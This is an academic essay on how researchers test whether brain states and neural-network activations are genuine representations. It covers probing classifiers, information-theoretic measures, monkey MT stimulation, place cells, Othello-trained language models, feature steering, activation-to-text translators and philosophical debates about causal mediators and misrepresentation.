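Most research on artificial representations still begins with probes, because activations are easy to record. It is harder to show that a readable signal is a state that the system relies on and that could be wrong.

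### What a probe measures

The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual probing procedure. Researchers run a trained network on many inputs, record the activations at some layer, and train a separate classifier, the probe, to predict a property such as whether a word is a noun from those activations. If the probe does well, they conclude that the network has learned information relevant to that property. This amounts to estimating the mutual information between the activations and the property, but the score also depends on the choice of probe and its training data.

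A low decoding score is hard to interpret. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) explains that a decoder gives only a lower limit on the information present, because it may be too simple to find the pattern or may have too few examples to learn from. Comparing scores is risky for the same reason. If a probe recovers one property better than another, the activations may still carry more information about the second in a form the probe misses.

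A high score can also mislead, because the probe may be reading something that merely goes along with the property. Pohl and colleagues use the example of a brain response to ripe apples. Suppose half the apples are ripe, 90% of the ripe ones are red, and 90% of the unripe ones are green. A cell that fires for every red apple and no green one lets a decoder guess ripeness correctly 90% of the time. Pohl and colleagues define the sensitivity of a response r to a feature s as

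sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

where I is mutual information and H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature before anyone looks at the response. For the cell and ripeness, this is 0.53 bits out of 1, or 0.53. But among apples of one colour, the firing says nothing about ripeness. With n for colour,

conditional sensitivity = I(s; r | n) / H(s | n) = 0 / 0.47 = 0

So if the cell represents anything, it represents colour. A researcher who never thought to measure colour would have missed this.

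Specificity, I(s; r) / H(r), is the share of the response's variation that the feature s explains. Invariance, 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s), is high when other features, n, explain little of the variation that remains once we know s. For the apple cell, invariance to colour is 0, because colour explains all the variation that ripeness does not.

Measures of specificity and invariance help to distinguish stages of processing that a powerful decoder would treat alike. Such a decoder can find an object's category in early visual areas, because later areas cannot add information about it. But groups of cells in the inferotemporal cortex, a later area, respond much more specifically to the category, and their responses change little when the object is rotated.

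Pohl and colleagues' remaining measure is functionality, which means that the brain uses the response. The best evidence for this comes from interventions, because observation alone can't rule out that a signal has spilled over into an area that plays no part in the task.

### What use has to explain

In 2007 the philosopher William Ramsey argued that a state needs more than a causal role to count as a representation. On his view, calling it a representation should help us explain something that we couldn't explain by calling it a link in a causal chain. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and Mental Representation*, discusses this as the "job-description" problem for theories based on causes and information.

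Brooke-Wilson (2019), in *Sources of Evidence for Neural Representation*, argues that correlation and an effect on behaviour are not enough to establish neural representation. A gun's firing pin illustrates the problem. It moves when someone pulls the trigger, and then it sets off the cartridge. Its movement carries information about the trigger, and the gun won't fire without it. Yet once we know what moves the pin and what it strikes, we gain nothing by adding that it represents the trigger as pulled.

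The problem is especially awkward for orders, whose job is to make something happen. Sprevak and Fallon report Zina Ward's answer that an order represents its outcome if it can bring that outcome about without depending on any one behaviour. A command to bring the hand to a cup would qualify if the arm could carry it out with different movements, depending on what was in the way.

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria for whether a pattern of activations in a language model represents a property. The pattern should carry information about the property, the model should use that information to perform its task, and the pattern should be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. Harding regards these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, since philosophers will specify them differently.

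Suppose the language model BERT is used to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that BERT misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. A probe could check whether the activations indicate "verb". To test whether that information caused the mistake, Harding proposes three interventions that leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Ablating removes the information, modifying changes it, and correcting puts it right.

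*Representation in large language models* accepts criteria similar to those for information and use but leaves out misrepresentation. It argues that representing or misrepresenting something explains nothing by itself, so the criteria for diagnosing representations need not include the possibility of error. This is reasonable if the criteria are only for finding candidates, since researchers may identify a state before they see it misrepresent anything. But a state that could never be wrong would only be a natural sign, as smoke is of fire, so a theory of representation still has to include the possibility of error.

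Combined with Pohl and colleagues' measures, the criteria suggest a sequence of tests:

1. Can a decoder recover the property better than it could from an untrained network, or from the input alone?
2. Can it still do so when related properties stay fixed?
3. Does removing the information harm performance more than an equally large change in a random direction?
4. If researchers change the state to indicate something else, does the system act as though that were true?
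5. When the system makes a mistake unprompted, does the state indicate the wrong value, and does correcting the state correct the behaviour?

The fourth test is the most informative because many kinds of damage can make a system perform worse, but few will make it behave correctly for a different situation.

### Motion cells and place cells

An area of the monkey's visual cortex called MT contains cells that each respond most to motion in one direction. In 1990 Salzman, Britten and Newsome had monkeys watch a patch of flickering dots, some of which moved together, and report which of two opposite directions those dots were moving in. On half the trials, the researchers passed a weak current through an electrode among cells that responded most to one of the two directions. In a larger series, published in 1992, the current significantly changed the monkeys' choices in 89 of 139 experiments.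 In 86 of those 89, it shifted the choices toward the direction the cells responded to most.

The current made the monkeys act as though the dots had moved differently, so it did more than disrupt the task. Pohl and colleagues add that chemical damage to MT specifically impairs the perception of motion, so the evidence comes from removing MT's activity as well as changing it. The experiments still leave some uncertainty about what the cells represent. The current might have affected the monkeys' decisions without changing what they saw. And because the dots' motion on the screen matched their motion across the retina, the results don't show which of these the cells represent.

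Research on number shows that a state can pass a test of whether the brain uses it while its content stays in dispute. When drugs silence certain cells in a monkey's parietal cortex, the monkey stops responding to how many things it sees. But in one study of people, the number that drew the strongest response from part of this cortex depended on the size of the items. The cells might therefore represent a mixture of number and size. Pohl and colleagues suggest that the brain may separate the two only when a task requires it.

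The evidence on place cells comes closer to meeting Ramsey's demand. When researchers stimulated cells that normally fire at a starting point or a reward site, the animal behaved as it normally does there, even though it was elsewhere. In another experiment, researchers stimulated a reward pathway in a sleeping animal's brain when a place cell fired spontaneously. After waking, the animal headed for the place where that cell normally fires.

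The cell gained its link with reward while the animal was asleep elsewhere and nothing in its surroundings was triggering the cell. A firing pin has no comparable use when nobody is pulling the trigger. A critic can still trace a chain of causes from the cell, through that link, to the animal's movements. But to explain why the animal went to that particular place, we have to mention where the cell normally fires.

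### A network that learned Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole position.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". Each of the 60 possible moves was a separate token, and the model's only task was to predict the next move. The model had eight layers, with 512 activations per token at each layer. It received no board, no rules and no information about which squares were neighbours.

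One version of the model learned from about 112,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. Before training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 93.29% of the time. This fell to 5.17% after training on championship games and 0.01% after training on random ones. Memorising games couldn't explain the improvement, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data.

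They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The lowest error rates at any layer were:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe did only slightly better than the linear one on the untrained network, so its flexibility can't explain the 1.7% error rate on the trained network, where training had made the board much easier to read.

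To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and changed the activations x in small steps until the probe read the disc as black:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the mismatch between the probe's reading and the desired board, and α sets the step size. The researchers repeated the edit at each later layer because those layers also use activations from earlier moves, which partly restored the original board.

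In one set of tests, the model's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors, judged against the edited board, before the edit and 0.12 after it. In another set, no sequence of legal moves could produce the edited boards, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is the best evidence in the study because the model had never seen a game that led to such a board. It couldn't have learned which moves usually follow, yet it chose moves that the rules would allow there.

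### Whose discs?

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the same network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that a linear probe can read this well. The failure of the earlier linear probes had suggested that the model stored the board in a more complicated form.

The earlier linear probes failed because recovering a disc's colour requires multiplication. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then m = cp is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move. To get the colour from m, a probe needs the product mp, which no weighted sum of m and p can supply. A linear probe could still distinguish empty squares from occupied ones. If it then guessed the colour of every disc, it would be wrong about half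 of the 47% of squares that have discs. That is an error rate of about 23.5% across all squares, close to what Li and colleagues found.

The result shows that a probe can decode a category that the model does not use. Black and white are the obvious categories for someone looking at a board, but the model did not need them, because the rules are the same for both players. The nonlinear probe had succeeded by computing the researchers' categories from the model's own. Once the researchers used the model's categories, they could also change its moves simply by adding and subtracting directions in its activations.

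Goldstein and Levinstein use the Othello model as a case study, and rightly treat carrying information and having an effect as separate conditions. It is less clear what the model's internal states are about. A program generated the 20 million random games, so there was no physical board for the states to represent. On Eliasmith's theory, the best candidate outside the network may be the list of moves, or the state of the program that produced it. The experiments show that the network uses a structure that matches an Othello position, which is weaker than showing that it represents a thing in the world.

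### Larger models and partial maps

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested the result on more models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The models learned similar features of the board, and the researchers matched these features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy. This makes it unlikely that the earlier finding was peculiar to one network. The accuracy and similarity are evidence that the models contain structured information about the board, but showing that a model uses this information still requires an intervention.

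*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a network can predict accurately while representing only part of the system it predicts. The researchers tested what trained networks carried over to new tasks. One network predicted the orbits of planets accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. They also trained Othello networks to reconstruct the board, and the incorrect reconstructions often allowed the same next moves as the real board.

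If a network's internal state is alike for two positions that allow the same moves, the state may represent the available moves rather than the position. Pohl and colleagues' measure of invariance suggests a test. A state that represents the position should be the same whenever different sequences of moves lead to the same board, but should change when the board changes, even if the legal moves do not. Li and colleagues' edits to the network's state don't settle which of the two it represents, because the researchers judged the edits only by the moves the network predicted afterward.

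Researchers have tested individual features in a similar way in models trained on ordinary text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* points out that a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge might just be a feature for bridges or famous landmarks. In Claude 3 Sonnet, such a feature responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge and only weakly to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks, which supports the more specific label.

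Amplifying the direction made the model talk constantly about the bridge, but this is weaker evidence of use than it seems, because a state pushed far beyond its normal range may have effects that it never has otherwise. Researchers could test use better by removing the direction, or by replacing it with the Brooklyn Bridge direction at normal strength and checking whether the model then gives the right answers for the Brooklyn Bridge.

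### Sentences from activations

A probe tests only for the property its designer chose. Some newer tools instead use a language model as the decoder, to describe activations in words. In one common design, researchers feed one model's activations into a second model and train the second to answer questions about them, using examples where the answers are already known. They then use the trained model to answer questions where the answers are unknown.

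In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team called this approach tractable but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The worry for a theory of content is that the translator may supply some of the content itself. Suppose it reads an activation and writes "a museum in Paris". The activation might encode only that the text mentions the Louvre, and the translator could add the rest from its own training. To check this, researchers could alter the first model so that it consistently places the Louvre in Lyon. If the translator still wrote "Paris", that detail would have come from the translator.

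Even a correct description may come from clues in the input. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found this problem in related experiments, where language models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. In one case, the labels described how a model balanced its own knowledge against a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome." Llama 3-70B predicted labels for the strength of its own knowledge with 46% accuracy. A simple probe reached 50% using only the initial encodings of two words, such as "France" and "Rome". The probe had no access to the later activations, so the model's accuracy was not evidence that it had used them to predict the labels.

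In another case, Singh and colleagues trained a probe on scrambled labels, so it learned an arbitrary direction in the activations. The models could have predicted the probe's output if they had access to that direction, but their accuracy fell almost to the level they would have reached by always choosing the more common answer.

Unlike these models, translators receive the activations, but the same control would help. If a second translator that saw only the prompt wrote equally good descriptions, the descriptions wouldn't show that the activations contained anything more than the prompt. If the first translator did better, that would show that the information was present, as a good probe does. Testing whether the model used the information would still require an intervention, such as editing the activation until the translator's sentence changed and checking whether the model's behaviour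 changed to match.

The translator can also distort a state's content because it can only use words, and may describe an unfamiliar state in the nearest human terms, much as the first Othello probes tested for black and white pieces. Its description can therefore help predict what a model will do without giving the exact content of the model's state.

### Representations or causal mediators

In a 2026 paper that Sprevak and Fallon summarise, the neuroscientist John Krakauer and William Ramsey object to this whole approach to testing for representation. They criticise an earlier version of Pohl and colleagues' framework, *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (2024), which asks whether a response is sensitive, specific, invariant and functional. They argue that a state can meet these standards and still be just a causal mediator, a step through which a stimulus affects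 behaviour. Calling it a representation would then add nothing to what we can explain or predict.

In the MT experiments, motion makes certain cells fire, and their firing makes the monkey choose a direction. These two facts are enough to predict the effects of electrical stimulation and damage, without assuming that the cells represent motion. Krakauer and Ramsey want a higher standard for calling a state a representation, which should depend, for example, on how higher-level computations use the state.

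In the published version, Pohl and colleagues partly avoid the objection by saying that the framework describes how neuroscientists study representations and "is not designed to address philosophical questions about what a representation is". But they also say that a combination of studies can provide strong evidence for a representation, and Krakauer and Ramsey could fairly ask what that evidence supports beyond the existence of a mediator.

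One way to meet their standard is to test whether a state plays its part in a particular computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins*, base their account of this on causal abstraction, which compares the causes and effects inside a system with the steps of a simpler algorithm. Suppose we think a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. We run it on 6 + 1 + 5, record the state that we think carries the sum of the first two, and put that state into the network while it works on 2 + 3 + 4. If we are right, the answer should change from 9 to 11, because the network is now adding 7 and 4.

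If such swaps work for many combinations, including new ones, the algorithm lets us predict results that we couldn't predict from knowing only that the state affects the answer. Krakauer and Ramsey could reply that we have only described a mediator in more detail, but the added detail specifies which value the state carries and how the next step uses it, which is close to what they demand. The test doesn't show what the 7 is a number of, so we still need a theory of content to determine that.

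The philosopher Ken Aizawa objects that this debate relies too much on correlations with a stimulus. Aizawa's *Evidence for Representation* instead recommends abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence. Scientists do this elsewhere when they can't observe a cause directly, and Aizawa's main example is Hodgkin and Huxley's research on nerve cells. In 1948, decades before the first recordings of place cells in 1971, the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats have cognitive maps, because this would explain how they found their way through mazes.

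The Othello research has a similar history. Before Li and colleagues looked inside a network, Toshniwal and colleagues (2021) had trained language models on chess and concluded from the models' moves that they seemed to track the board, which gave later researchers something to look for.

Aizawa also asks whether recordings of single cells are observations of representations, as Thomson and Piccinini hold, or whether inferring a representation from a firing rate takes another abduction. Either way, an abductive argument works against Krakauer and Ramsey only if the representation explains the behaviour better than a mediator would. Aizawa does not claim to have a rule for choosing between rival explanations or a theory of how scientists should combine behavioural evidence with recordings.

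The case for calling a state a representation is strongest when the state helps to explain several kinds of behaviour, or behaviour when the thing it represents is absent, as with the sleeping animal. An artificial network could pass a similar test if a single edit to its state for a city changed its answers about distances, train journeys and the local language, and the new answers were consistent with each other.

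### When an error is misrepresentation

A system can fail without misrepresenting anything. If someone pours water into the computer that runs a chatbot, the chatbot stops, but it doesn't represent the Louvre as being in Lyon. For Harding, a representation is incorrect if the rest of the system interacts with it in the usual way and processes the input as though the input had a property it lacks. So the error must have a particular content, and later processing must treat that content as usual.

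The edited Othello network fits this description. Its moves were illegal in the real game but would have been legal on a different board. If researchers had replaced the activations with random numbers, the network might have chosen just as many illegal moves, but no single board would have made them all legal.

Misrepresentation also doesn't require a fault. *Use and usability* gives the example of someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image reaching the eyes. At first, the person reaches left for an object on the right. The visual system works as well as before, and its states carry just as much information about where things are. A decoder trained with the glasses on would recover every position correctly. The states are wrong because of how the person uses them to reach.

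Philosophers disagree about such cases. Harding notes that an incorrect representation may come from a fault in the earlier part of a network, or from an unusual input that the network processes normally. Under some theories based on selection history, only the fault produces misrepresentation. That seems wrong to exclude the error caused by the prism glasses, although such a theory could still treat it as misrepresentation at a later stage, where the person judges the object's position.

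Spontaneous errors are the most convincing because they don't depend on an artificial change to the system. When monkeys had to report the orientation of a pattern that had none, the activity of single cells in the primary visual cortex predicted the monkeys' reports better than chance. Random variation in the cells may have caused the monkeys to see an orientation that wasn't there. But this is only a correlation, and something else could have influenced both the cells and the reports.

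In an artificial network, researchers can also test for misrepresentation by changing the internal state. If BERT rejects the sentence about waltzes because it misrepresents a noun as a verb, a probe should read "verb" at that word, and changing the state to "noun" should make BERT accept the sentence. Researchers would also need to show that the same change doesn't make BERT accept sentences that are ungrammatical for other reasons, since the edit might otherwise be pushing it toward accepting everything. The evidence would be stronger if the mistake had other effects consistent with representing "waltzes" as a verb, such as BERT predicting an object for it.

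All these tests depend on an assumption about what the system should have done. BERT's task is to judge grammar, so there is a standard by which "verb" is wrong. Researchers could find the state that makes the chatbot place Montreal north of Paris, edit it and reverse the answer, but whether that state had misrepresented the cities would still depend on the theory of content.
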